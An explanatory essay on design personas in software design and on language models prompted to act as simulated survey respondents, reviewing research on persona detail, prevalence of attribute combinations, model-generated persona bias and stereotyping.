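# Persona-based design and its systematic errors in understanding people: what carries over to language models that simulate users

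## Design personas and language models that play them

In software design, a persona is a short description of an invented person who represents a group of real users. It includes a name, usually an age and a job, some habits and skills, and what the person wants from the product. Designers, programmers and managers consult it when they have to settle a question and have no real user to ask. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have debated personas for more than twenty years and have described several ways they mislead the teams that rely on them.

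A *design persona* is a written portrait of an invented person, meant to stand for a group of real users and guide design decisions. Since about 2022, researchers have also given such portraits to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and had the models answer questions as the person described. People now use "persona" for the original document, the instruction to the model, and the character the model plays. The errors known from design practice may or may not carry over to language models, and working out which ones could requires knowing how personas work in each setting.

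### Cooper's pretend users

The software designer Alan Cooper brought design personas to a wide audience. In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (1999), he objected to the phrase "the user" because he thought software teams changed its meaning to suit themselves. A programmer who wants to give people direct access to the file system imagines an expert who will cope, but the same programmer imagines a docile beginner when it is easier to take people through a rigid series of dialogue boxes. Cooper called this figure the "elastic user". He also warned of "self-referential design", in which programmers picture themselves as the user.

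His remedy was a pretend person, drawn so specifically that nobody could stretch her. It was not enough that a persona called Emilee drove to work; she had to drive a dark-blue 1991 Toyota with a scrape on the bumper. He held that a persona should be precise before it is accurate, meaning that a definite description matters more than exactly the right one. He ruled out averages, since nobody has 2.3 children. And where an unexpected detail might make colleagues doubt the persona, he chose the expected one: his nurse would be a woman. One of the short personas in the book runs roughly like this:

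> Shannon keeps the accounts at a health spa in Tempe, Arizona. She doesn't understand the web, email, networks or the file system, but she is brilliant with Excel and can produce a new spreadsheet with charts of the spa's sales in moments.

Cooper used the persona Shannon to show that computer skill does not follow a single scale from novice to expert. Her description consists of *attributes*, single statements that one could check against a real person: her job, her town, her trouble with email, her talent for spreadsheets. The *prevalence* of a set of attributes is the share of a population for whom all of them are true. Adding an attribute can only lower the prevalence or leave it unchanged.

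For each project, Cooper's firm drew up three to twelve personas and then chose which to design for. One client, Remedy, sold software for running a technical help desk and wanted it to be easier to use. The designers invented Leo, a marketing assistant who sometimes needs help with his computer; Ted, who answers the help-desk telephone; and Alison, who goes from office to office doing repairs. Ted was the main user of the existing product, but the designers chose to design for Leo because they concluded that the real improvement would be to let him request help from his own computer without going through Ted.

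Designers also used personas to settle arguments. When a programmer worried that someone might want to print, the designers replied that Rosemary, the persona for that product, had no interest in printing. How well she represented real users depended on what the designers had learnt before they wrote her. Cooper maintained that his teams discovered their personas during an investigation and made up only the names and personal details.

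Cooper's first persona started with interviews. In a later essay, quoted in Boxes and Arrows' *Personas and the Role of Design Documentation*, he recalled talking in 1983 to seven or eight likely users of a project-management program he was writing. One of them, Kathy, scheduled staff at an advertising agency. While his slow computer processed the code, he walked around a golf course, playing a project manager loosely based on Kathy and demanding functions from the program out loud. In *The Origin of Personas*, Cooper calls Chuck, Cynthia and Rob the first true personas. He created them after interviews on another project had shown three groups of users with different goals, tasks and skills.

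### Tying the portrait to data

Cooper's book gives little guidance on how a sceptical colleague could check a persona. In *Personas, Participatory Design and Product Development*, Grudin and Pruitt (2002) observed that his claims rested on anecdote and appeals to reason, and that he did not describe in detail how to construct a persona. Both worked at Microsoft, where early attempts at personas had gone badly, partly because the characters had no clear basis in data. They still thought the technique was powerful, and wanted personas to convey the findings of other research to people who would never read the reports.

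*Personas* (Pruitt and Grudin, 2003) describes how to create personas. A team starts with a large market study that divides customers into segments, picks the segments that matter most to the business, and adds detail from field studies, focus groups and interviews. Team members cut individual facts out of the research documents, pin them to a wall in related groups, and write each persona's story from those groups. They end up with three to six personas. The largest effort took 22 people about two months.

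Each persona then gets a "foundation document". The one for Patrick Blakeman, a small-business owner, includes his typical day, work, household, goals, fears and computer skills, the size of the market he represents, and a list of references at the end. Footnotes and links connect his characteristics to the supporting studies. Because those studies are often hard to combine, the team also visits real users who broadly match the persona to check whether the details match too. Pruitt and Grudin admitted that they had not quite traced every statement to data and had not formally measured the personas' effect on products.

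They did show how a team can use personas to choose features. In their example, three personas stand for 50, 35 and 15 per cent of the market. The team scores each proposed feature for each persona, from −1 (it would annoy or harm the person) to +2 (the person would love it), multiplies the scores by the market weights and adds up the results. A feature with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 2×50 + 1×35 + 1×15 = 150 and goes to the top of the list. One with −1, 1 and 0 gets −15, and the team should probably drop it. The weights can come from market data, but the scores are somebody's judgement of how an invented person would react. If the first persona liked the top feature (+1) instead of loving it, the total would fall from 150 to 100, level with another feature in the same table.

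Pruitt and Grudin saw this kind of judgement as the technique's great strength. People constantly predict what others will do from partial knowledge, a capacity psychologists call theory of mind. A team told that 20 per cent of its target users have bought mobile phones may not conclude much from it, but if the team hears that Sondra, a persona its members know well, has bought one, they can start working out how her behaviour will change. Personas are meant to support such predictions even when their files don't cover the new situation, but this also means the team can make an unsupported guess without anybody marking it as one.

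### What the writer had to go on

Pruitt and Grudin's personas took months to build. Don Norman, a design researcher and former Apple employee, often had a few hours with a client and built personas from intuition. *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus* (Norman, 2004) describes a workshop for a software company whose customers included American college students. Without using any data, the participants invented a hard-working single mother at a community college, a serious full-time student and an idler who wanted a degree with minimal effort. They judged the personas by whether everyone in the room felt they knew people like that. Norman concluded that a persona must reflect the target group but does not always need a large body of research. This leaves open how a team without research would know whether its personas reflect the group.

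Most persona writers use some kind of data. *How to Create Personas* (Jansen, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reviews 74 articles and compares the main approaches. Interviews and observation help explain why people behave as they do, but the samples are small and the writer's biases can affect the result. Statistical methods group large numbers of users by their recorded behaviour or survey answers, and the software or the team then gives each group a name and a face. One such system, Automatic Persona Generation, works from tens of millions of interactions and produces ten personas by default. It handles large datasets well, but its profiles include little about users' goals, and statistical grouping in general can hide small groups of users within large ones. Many teams mix the approaches. Whichever approach a team uses, the finished pages look much alike, with a portrait, a name, an age and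 a few lines of text, so a reader cannot tell from the page alone how much evidence supports the persona.

### From acting a persona to prompting one

In Norman's workshops, one participant studied the persona and acted the part, and the others questioned this player as an "expert informant" while they designed. The idler kept answering "I don't care", but made it plain that he wanted a system that demanded nothing of him. A language model can also play the persona. It is given a *persona prompt*, which is text that tells it which person to answer or act as. A *simulated user* is a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks under a persona prompt, in place of a real person.

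The researcher starts with the persona's description, which for Shannon might be the three sentences above rewritten in the second person ("You are Shannon..."). The researcher then adds a question or a task, such as whether she would like the program to email her a sales report every Monday, to be answered yes or no.

To answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Shannon may therefore answer no the first time a question is asked and yes the second. The answer comes from patterns in the text the model learnt from, not from looking up what accountants in Tempe want. In nearly all models now in public use, it also comes from *instruction tuning*, which is further training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows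 requests. This includes training on human ratings of the model's answers.

Finally, the researcher pools many answers, either by asking the model the same question a hundred times with Shannon's description or by asking it once with each of a hundred different descriptions. Both methods yield a percentage. The first percentage reflects how evenly the model's probabilities divide for one description. Only the second method might reproduce the *variation* that matters to a survey, which is how much people differ from each other in their answers or behaviour.

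The best-known early use of the second method came from political science. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues turned the background details of real respondents to American surveys, such as age, race and party, into short first-person life stories. They had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, continue each story with, for example, a choice of presidential candidate. They called the resulting collections "silicon samples" and reported that the patterns of answers resembled those in the human surveys quite closely. The version of GPT-3 they used had no instruction tuning, so the work is now mainly of interest as the origin of the idea and tells us little about how a current assistant would do.

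### Models that write personas

A language model can also write a persona instead of playing one. A *generated persona* is a persona description written wholly or partly by a language model, and its reader may well be a human designer. The two uses are easy to confuse because they can share a character. Sun and colleagues used a persona called Shea, a 33-year-old woman with Down syndrome, in both ways. One prompt listed her age, her job in a shop and her interests as a sample, so that the model would write profiles in the same layout. Another told the model that it was Shea, "bursting with enthusiasm and confidence", so that it would answer questions as her. That prompt specified her enthusiasm before anyone had asked a question.

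Both examples appear in *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025), which analyses 83 prompts from 27 research articles. The articles come from a larger review, *How Is Generative AI Used for Persona Development?* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025). That review covers 52 articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that researchers used models at every stage, from collecting data to evaluating the finished personas. Salminen and colleagues use "persona prompt" more broadly than the definition above, for any prompt that creates, evaluates or uses a persona. In 22 of the 27 articles, researchers had a model write personas. In seven they had it predict something from a persona's point of view, such as a numerical rating, and in four they had it evaluate personas; some did more than one. The 83 prompts are therefore better evidence about generated personas than about simulated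 users.

The researchers mostly asked for demographics. Salminen and colleagues counted 150 mentions of attributes in the prompts, of which 78 were demographic. Age appeared in 16 articles, name in 12, and occupation and gender in 11 each, and 21 of the 27 articles included at least one demographic attribute. Goals and needs came up only twice each. This is a considerable departure from Cooper, who defined a persona by its goals and distinguished personas by their different sets of goals. The personas also had fewer attributes, about 5.5 on average compared with 8.8 in an earlier study of data-driven personas, and in 11 articles the researchers limited the length of the output.

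In 20 of the 27 articles, the researchers inserted data or variables into the prompt, but a variable may be no more than a job title dropped into a template. Salminen and colleagues still recommended that researchers put primary data about users into their prompts. OpenAI's GPT models accounted for about three quarters of the models used. Only eight articles disclosed the model's settings, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The analysis did not test whether any style of prompt gives better personas. It describes what researchers did in those years, with models that newer ones have since replaced.

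### Two chains from data to decision

Shannon on a poster and Shannon in a prompt take a similar route from evidence to action.

| Link | Design persona | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Interviews, surveys, usage records, or only the writer's experience | The same sources for the description, plus the model's training text |
| Description | The persona document | The persona prompt, with a question or task |
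| Inference | A colleague imagines what the person would do | The model produces an answer, once or many times |
| Decision | The team builds, changes or drops a feature | The team does likewise, or a researcher reports a finding |

Errors can enter at each link. The data may cover the wrong people, or too few. The description may combine attributes that rarely occur together, or leave out the one that matters for the question. At the third link, a colleague fills the gaps from experience of other people and a model fills them from its training, and there is no reason to expect them to make the same errors. Finally, the team may rely too heavily on the answer, as when it decides against printing for all users because Rosemary isn't interested in it.

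Some safeguards apply to the early links. *Grounding* means building a persona or simulated user from records of identifiable real people, so that its claims can be traced to data. Pruitt and Grudin's footnotes partly do this. Generating personas tends to weaken grounding, because a model can write the description as well as the answers. Chaoran Chen and colleagues, who used 12 prompts, the most in the collection, had a model write a persona's description, daily schedule, browsing history and social media posts. They fed the output of some prompts into others. Salminen and colleagues warn that a fault in one prompt can carry into later steps and be hard to find.

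One practical advantage of simulated users is that the model's answers are recorded, so a researcher can put the same questions to real people and compare. When a designer guesses how a persona such as Shannon would respond, it is usually in a meeting, and nobody records the guess.

### Matching the total and matching the person

Simulated answers can be compared with real ones in two ways. *Aggregate accuracy* is how closely simulated answers match the totals or averages of a real group, and *individual accuracy* is how closely they match the answers of the particular people being simulated. Only aggregate accuracy can be measured for an invented persona such as Shannon, because she has no real answers to compare. Measuring individual accuracy requires simulating real people, using a description of each one.

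Suppose 100 people answer a question and 60 say yes. A simulation of the same people also produces 60 yes answers, but assigns them at random, so each person has a 60 per cent chance of a simulated yes. On average, 36 of the 60 people who said yes will get a simulated yes, and 16 of the 40 who said no will get a simulated no. The simulation therefore matches about 52 people out of 100, while flipping a coin for each person would match about 50. Other ways of assigning the 60 yes answers could match as few as 20 people or as many as 100, so a correct total doesn't show how many individual answers the simulation got right.

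The error would show up in the results for subgroups. Suppose half of the 100 people are under forty, and 40 of these 50 said yes, compared with 20 of the 50 older people. The random simulation would be expected to produce about 30 yes answers in each half, so a company deciding which age group to build for would miss the large difference between them.

A simulation can also match more individuals while getting the total wrong. One that answers yes for everybody matches 60 people, eight more than the random one, but its total is wrong by 40 and its answers do not vary. The score expected by chance also depends on the question. If 90 of the 100 people had said yes, a simulation with the right total and randomly assigned answers would match 82 of them on average (81 on yes and one on no). A report that simulated users agreed with real ones 82 per cent of the time could therefore describe a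 simulation that used no information about any individual.

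## Adding details to a persona

Patrick Blakeman is Pruitt and Grudin's persona of a small-business owner. Each detail in his file makes him easier to picture but excludes the real business owners for whom it is untrue. Chapman and Milham argued in *The Personas' New Clothes* (2006) that a team therefore cannot tell how many people, if any, a detailed persona describes. They worked at Microsoft, where Chapman had counted more than 200 personas in use.

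Chapman and Milham applied the argument to carefully researched personas too. Suppose one footnote in Patrick's file cites a study in which 40 per cent of owners do their own accounts, and another cites a study in which 30 per cent work from home. Data support both attributes, but neither study necessarily measured how many owners do both. To work out how common a persona is, a team has to know how often all the persona's attributes occur together. Chapman and Milham knew of no persona for which anyone had shown this.

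They used Patrick for a rough calculation. In the published list of his characteristics they counted at least 21 attributes. They then imagined that each was a yes-or-no matter, true of half the population and independent of the others, so that knowing one attribute of a person gives no clue to the rest. The prevalence is then a half multiplied by itself 21 times:

0.5²¹ ≈ 0.00000048, or 0.000048 per cent

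That is one person in about 2.1 million, or about 134 people in the United States at the time. Chapman and Milham had no evidence for any of the assumptions behind this figure and did not offer it as an estimate of how many Patricks there are. They complained that nobody else had the evidence to replace those assumptions.

### When attributes go together

The figure of 134 depends heavily on the attributes being independent, and real attributes rarely are. People with young children are more likely to own a large car, and people who dislike computers are less likely to write their own spreadsheets. The exact prevalence is the product of a series of shares: the share of people with the first attribute, the share of *those* people who also have the second, the share of people with both who have the third, and so on. If 95 per cent of the people who match Patrick's first twenty attributes also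 match the twenty-first, adding that attribute reduces the number of matching people by only 5 per cent.

When a team knows only how common each attribute is by itself, it can still set limits. Say 60 per cent of customers drive to work and 70 per cent have children at home. At most 60 per cent can do both, because everyone in the combined group must be among the drivers. At least 30 per cent must do both, because the 40 per cent who don't drive and the 30 per cent without children exclude at most 70 per cent between them. Independence would give 42 per cent. For K attributes with shares p₁ to p_K, the same reasoning gives:

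- upper bound: the smallest of the shares
- lower bound: p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K − (K − 1), or zero if that is negative

With Patrick's 21 attributes at 50 per cent each, anywhere from none to half of the population could have all 21. That could mean no Patricks at all or well over a hundred million. The range is narrow only when nearly everybody has every attribute. If each attribute were true of 99 per cent of people, at least 79 per cent would have all 21, but such a persona would hardly distinguish one kind of user from another.

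### The 2008 test

Two years later Chapman and Milham, with three co-authors, replaced the imaginary half-and-half attributes with survey data. Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, began with a published persona called Kathleen, a 33-year-old stay-at-home mother in Seattle who drives her two children to school in a Volvo and is thinking of buying a rear-seat entertainment system. They treated her description as a conjunction, a list of statements joined by "and". The people she represents are everyone for whom all the statements hold:

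{x : A(x) and B(x) and C(x) and …}

Each statement corresponds to one of a fixed set of mutually exclusive answers to a survey question. Kathleen's age, 33, becomes "31–40" because very few people would match it exactly. The model excludes photographs and details that no survey covers, so the number of matching respondents is an upper estimate of the persona's prevalence.

If a question has n equally common answers, each one is true of 1/n of the respondents. With independent attributes, the expected prevalence is:

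Pr(persona) = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/n_K

To predict prevalence without knowing the number of answer options for every question, the researchers used the geometric mean of the possible numbers. For questions with two, three or four options, this is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4, about 2.88. The predicted prevalence for five such attributes is (1/2.88)⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

They compared these predictions with six market-research surveys. Four covered American computer users, with 665, 786, 916 and 10,307 respondents. The other two covered 268 consumers in France and 1,915 IT administrators in the United States. They added two simulated datasets of 2,000 cases each, with groups of strongly related variables, as in a good personality test. For each dataset, a program generated 10,000 random descriptions of two to eleven attributes, using questions with up to eleven possible answers. It picked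 common answers more often than rare ones and counted the respondents who matched each whole description.

Prevalence fell quickly in every dataset as the number of attributes rose. With nine or more attributes, even a description at the 99th percentile, which matched more people than 99 per cent of the random descriptions, matched nobody in five of the six surveys, including all the consumer surveys. With seven or more, it matched more than 0.3 per cent of respondents only in the survey of IT administrators. After a transformation to correct for skew, the correlation between predicted and observed prevalence ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 in the real surveys and was about 0.86 in the simulated ones. The simple formula therefore predicts the overall decline reasonably well, but it predicts the prevalence of any particular description poorly.

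If nobody in a survey matches a persona, how rare such people must be depends on the size of the survey. With no matches among 268 people, the true prevalence could still be about 1 per cent. With none among 10,307, it is probably below 0.03 per cent, but in a country of 250 million adults that could still mean 75,000 people. That might be enough for a specialist product, but it is far too few for a persona meant to represent a third of the market.

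The program chose attributes at random, but a persona's author does not. Someone who has interviewed several mothers in Seattle has seen which attributes occur together, whereas the program could pair two common answers that almost nobody gives at once. An authored persona might therefore match many more people. Chapman and colleagues suggested using their method to check whether a persona matches more people than random descriptions of the same length, but they did not try it on a real persona. They also did not test whether personas are useful, and they accepted that a persona might inspire good design even if it describes nobody.

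Cooper might also have objected that he never meant the scrape on Emilee's bumper as a claim about the market. If Kathleen drove a Toyota, she would presumably want the entertainment system just as much. The relevant group for this purchase is perhaps parents who make long car journeys and have money to spare, and it could be large even if nobody in it matches Kathleen's full description. This is a good answer, but the persona description doesn't mark which attributes the decision depends on, and a colleague who has to guess may pick the wrong ones.

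### Why detail is convincing

Adding details to a persona makes it more believable but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the error behind this, which they called the *conjunction fallacy*, in 1983. They told people about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one group about 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people were judging by resemblance. Linda does not resemble most people's idea of a bank teller, and adding feminism makes the description fit her better.

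Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", a majority still made the mistake. In a different problem, the mistake became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

Kathleen's school run affects a design team in much the same way. A colleague who doubts that a woman in Seattle wants a screen in the back of her car may be persuaded on hearing about her two children and the car pool. A woman with those attributes probably is more likely to want the product, but each added detail also means that fewer women fit the description. A convincing account of why Kathleen would buy the system doesn't show how many customers are like her, so the team would do better to ask how many of its last 100 customers regularly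 drove children anywhere.

### A model answers for anyone

When an analyst filters a survey for all of Kathleen's attributes and no respondents remain, the empty table shows that the survey has no data on people like her. A language model with the same attributes in its persona prompt produces an answer anyway, and that answer looks no different from one for a far more common sort of person. It can do this by generalising from text about people who share some of the attributes. Statisticians also estimate small groups from larger ones, but their margins of error widen when they have less data. A simulated user's reply usually comes with no margin of error, even for an unusual combination of attributes.

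Simulated answers are also harder to check against real people when the group is small. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models up to eight attributes of each American respondent to the World Values Survey, including age, education, income and religion. The models answered 31 of the survey's questions with the persona and again without it. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers that matched the respondent's own fell from 37.0 to 36.6 per cent with the persona. For Qwen3-4B it rose from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent. Random guessing would have scored about 27 per cent. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups. Qwen's score for farm owners rose by six points, for example, but there were only four of them, too few to tell whether the persona improved the simulation or the change was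 noise. Both models are small, and one dates from 2023, so the near-zero overall effect may not hold for better models.

Researchers can avoid the empty cell by copying each persona from a real person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) did this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona prompt listed 31 attributes taken from the person's answers. One prompt describes a 47-year-old Polish woman with 14 years of education who is coping on her present income, and then gives her answers to 21 questions about values, such as how much she cares about following rules. The model then chose an answer to one of 15 further questions, such as how worried she is about climate change.

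Each of these descriptions fits at least one person, and usually only one. Yet a statistical model that used all 31 attributes explained only 19 per cent of the variance (a standard measure of spread) in people's answers to the 21 values questions. In the simulated answers, the part that the attributes explained was 2.4 times as large for GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real people with similar profiles differ a good deal, but the simulated answers followed the profiles much more closely. The correlation between a simulated answer and the same person's real answer was only 0.26 to 0.28.

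Most of the 31 attributes also had little effect on any particular answer. For each question, Suchecki and Florès identified the three attributes that GPT-5-mini relied on most and removed them from 1,000 of the personas. This eliminated about half of the variation due to the persona, and the 28 remaining attributes compensated for less than a fifth of what the missing three had contributed. A long persona prompt may therefore work like a short one whose relevant lines vary by question.

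### Simple personas against customer profiles

If most details make no difference, leaving them out should do no harm, and in one comparison the shorter personas did much better. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes two tasks in which simulated users predicted whether a marketing email would get a high or low click rate and whether a company's social media posts would get high or low engagement. The researchers averaged the predictions of all the personas in a group and counted how often the result was correct. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Some personas had only an age and a gender. Others were "ideal customer profiles", such as Priya Sharma, a 27-year-old software engineer in Bengaluru who wants low fares and easy rebooking from her airline.

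| Persona prompt | Emails | Fashion posts | Airline posts | Technology posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 48.9% | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| Age and gender | 70.0% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Customer profile, generated automatically | 58.6% | 50.6% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| Customer profile specific to the brand | not tested | 51.5% | 47.3% | 53.5% |

Ten points or so is a large difference, but the personas differed in more than their amount of detail. GPT-5.2 wrote the customer profiles with the help of web searches, and people checked only that they were plausible. The profiles described ideal buyers, who may be a small part of the audience that clicks on an email or likes a post. A plain set of ages and genders may cover that audience better. The researchers also scored the average prediction against the response of a whole audience, so the result concerns aggregate accuracy. It does not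 show whether a detailed description of a particular customer would predict her behaviour less well than her age and gender would.

Extra prose about the same facts seems to make little difference. In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers kept the attributes fixed and varied the writing from a 12-token table to a narrative of more than 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Accuracy on the engagement task ranged from 53.8 to 63.7 per cent with no steady trend, and a 15-token version tied for best with one of 1,570 tokens. In another test, they expanded ten personas by more than 1,000 tokens each. The personas that had agreed best and worst with human moral judgements before the expansion still did so afterwards.

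*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing demographic and personality details from the prompt had no consistent effect on how closely simulated changes of opinion matched human ones. With one model, Qwen3-32B, removing the demographic details worsened the match, and then removing the personality details as well improved it.

### Details that a model made up

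A designer who invents a detail for Patrick at least knows that it is invented. When a model expands a persona, its guesses arrive in the same form as the facts the researcher supplied. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, compared four kinds of persona that contained increasing amounts of generated text:

1. Age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data with no model involved.
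2. The same, plus facts such as income and occupation that a model chose from fixed lists.
3. The same, plus open-ended entries such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
4. A free description that a model wrote from the census facts.

Six models produced about a million personas. The researchers then had models vote as these people in the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, and answer 500 questions from opinion surveys. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. As the personas included more generated content, the simulated electorate moved further to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The drift also appeared for the two earlier elections, whose results were presumably in the training text. It appeared, too, when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

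The effect extended beyond politics. Simulated users with more generated detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so they could show that the preferences shifted but not that they became less accurate. A likely reason for the shift is that the descriptions became more positive as the model had more freedom in writing them, with many mentions of family, community and pride and hardly any of hardship. However, the direction can depend on the model, as Yi-34B Chat leaned strongly to the right.

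Suppose half of the people with a certain age, sex, race and state vote Democratic, but the writing model gives 80 per cent of them a liberal outlook. The voting model receives that outlook as a fact about each person and mostly votes accordingly, so the simulated Democratic share ends up nearer 80 per cent than 50. Because the writing model had only the four census facts, the political details it added contained no new information about the real voters, but they did introduce the model's own bias.

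In this experiment, a model generated every added detail. The result is good evidence against letting a model fill out a persona meant to represent a population, but it doesn't show that detail itself is harmful.

### When more detail helps

Adding recorded details about real people, by contrast, made simulations more accurate in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). The study used three open models to simulate 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades. The prompts started with up to 38 demographic facts per person, then added the person's other answers in four steps, up to 728. The models answered 183 held-back questions. Between the shortest and longest prompts, the average accuracy score, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose by 5.2 points. The correlation between simulated and real answers, which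 measures how well the simulation predicts who will score higher than whom, rose by about 0.22, and in the best case from 0.30 to 0.59.

The gains were uneven. The first quarter of the extra answers did not improve accuracy on average, and the last quarter added almost nothing to the correlation. Starting with the questions on which people differ most was no better than adding questions in random order. Prompt length itself did not explain the gains. When the researchers left the persona blank, one of the models scored 65 to 66 per cent throughout, compared with 71 per cent using demographics and 76 per cent using all the details.

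In an earlier, similar study, detail appeared to add almost nothing. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 experiments in which a model imitated real Americans who had already answered about 500 questions. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, the model was 74.8 per cent accurate when given all of a person's answers and 74.6 per cent accurate when given 14 demographic facts, a difference well within chance. With no information about the person, it scored 73.4 per cent. A simulation can evidently get most of this score by guessing near the usual answer, which leaves little for details to improve. The correlation is a better measure of whether details distinguish people, and in both studies it changed more than accuracy did when details were added.

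The questions differed too. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew their held-back questions at random from the same survey as the persona, a survey of work, housing, migration and family. Someone's answers about her job and rent are likely to bear on other questions about those subjects. The American experiments included topics far from the background questionnaire, such as digital certificates for luxury goods, for which hundreds of earlier answers may have contained little relevant information.

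Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, directly tested the relevance of persona attributes. They used six models and four surveys from Germany and the United States, and gave each persona just five attributes, chosen separately for every question. Picking the five survey answers most strongly correlated with the answer to be predicted worked best. Having the model choose the attributes worked less well, and its choices often changed when it was prompted again. Persona prompts also did better on questions that divide people than on those where nearly everyone agrees, while the reverse was true of prompts without a persona. This makes sense because models tend to give the majority view by default, and a persona can only move them away from it. Fröhling and colleagues also cite earlier work in which irrelevant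 details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered models' scores on some tasks by up to 30 points.

Relevance explains much of the disagreement between these studies, but details that help a model simulate individuals may not help it simulate groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examined simulated differences between supporters of political parties. With Qwen3.8, the simulated difference was off from a human reference by 20.5 points when the prompt contained a few standard background facts, and by 29.2 points when it contained a written summary of the person. With GPT-5.4, the summary did slightly better than party alone (23.7 against 26.1 points). The reference came from a different sample, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, but they don't support a general rule that more detail is better.

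*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated personality scores came closer to those of human populations as the profiles became more detailed and realistic, and proposes this as a general rule. Because detail and realism increased together, the improvement could equally have come from realism. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) supports the realism explanation. It concludes that personas help when they contain evidence of how people behave and when they represent the population being studied, and that researchers should first use any answers they already have from the survey they want to simulate.

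Following this advice requires data from real people. Fröhling and colleagues could choose the right five attributes because thousands of respondents had already answered the question whose answers they were predicting. A team with a new product usually has no such data. It can use data on a similar question if there is any, but otherwise it has to judge which of Kathleen's details matter, as it would with a persona on a poster.

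## Stereotypes that fill the gaps

Kathleen's description includes her age, her two children and her Volvo, but not whether she would install a software update without help. A colleague who needs to know will usually guess from beliefs about people like her, such as mothers in their thirties. These beliefs are *stereotypes*, generalisations about a group that people apply to its individual members. Personas encourage stereotyping because the reader has only a name, a photograph and a few facts, and has to predict the rest. A language model that plays Kathleen also has to fill in what her description leaves out, using patterns from text about people like her.

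### How readers complete a persona

*Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?* (Turner and Turner, 2010) explains that stereotyping is a hard habit to break because it saves effort. In its example, someone looking for a school's caretaker will probably approach an older man before a young woman, and will often be right. The paper concludes that a designer who creates a persona very probably creates a stereotype, because picturing a kind of person means recalling what that kind of person is supposed to be like. This happens quickly, even in people who believe they don't stereotype.

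Stereotypes can also change how people interpret what they see. Turner and Turner cite experiments in which some people saw a nudge as a playful shove when a white person gave it and as a violent push when a black person did. A persona who often calls the help desk might likewise seem thorough or helpless, depending on the persona's photograph.

Turner and Turner also had 42 of their own male students design an iPhone app for women. Almost all of them described a successful, busy, sociable and attractive user in her mid-twenties. A year later, a similar group of 51 students did the exercise without being told to design for women, and most of their users were busy, sociable young men.

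This second stereotype was fairly accurate, as Turner and Turner conceded. Men made up 78.4 per cent of the students' personas and, according to a market report, 75 per cent of British iPhone users in 2009. Most users in the report were aged 18 to 44, as were 87 per cent of the personas. However, young men describing people like themselves would have produced much the same figures. The comparison covers only age and sex, so it doesn't show whether real iPhone users were as busy or sociable as the invented ones.

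Even an accurate generalisation can mislead a team that makes every persona typical. If a team creates three personas of iPhone users and gives each the more common sex, all three will be men, although one user in four is a woman. Marsden and Pröbster (2019) make the general point in *Personas and Identity* that, because a set usually has fewer than ten personas, a team that tries to make it representative will leave out people with minority attributes.

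### Can data prevent it?

Stereotypes can affect what data researchers collect, although some persona researchers believe that personas derived from data are safe from stereotyping, especially when software does the analysis. Marsden and Pröbster call this position "immunity", one of three they distinguish. Turner and Turner describe a project at Deutsche Telekom in which an all-female team prepared kits for participants to record their lives, as inspiration for new mobile phones. The team supplied rubber, leather, fabric and fur for making collages, but no steel or iron. Its questions mentioned handbags and the need for security, and focused more on the home than the workplace. The team's assumptions had limited what participants were likely to tell them, even though the answers were real data.

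Accurate data doesn't stop readers from stereotyping. Even if a system such as Automatic Persona Generation groups users correctly, a reader can use each persona's name and face to infer many traits that the data never covered.

Other researchers think stereotypes are inevitable, or even useful, because a familiar type is easy to recognise. Cooper took roughly this view when he made his nurse persona a woman so that colleagues would not doubt her. Marsden and Pröbster object that such a persona feels authentic only because it matches an image the designers already had, and so gives them a false sense of understanding users.

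Designers may nevertheless be under pressure to use stereotypes. In 2016 Nicola Marsden and Maren Haag published interviews with usability experts about the conflicts that personas cause at work. Drawing on this research, *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping* (Hill, Haag and colleagues, 2017) reports that designers felt they had to justify their personas to software developers, who seemed to accept a persona only if it had an empirical basis or matched a mainstream stereotype. A team that cannot afford empirical research therefore has a reason to choose the stereotype.

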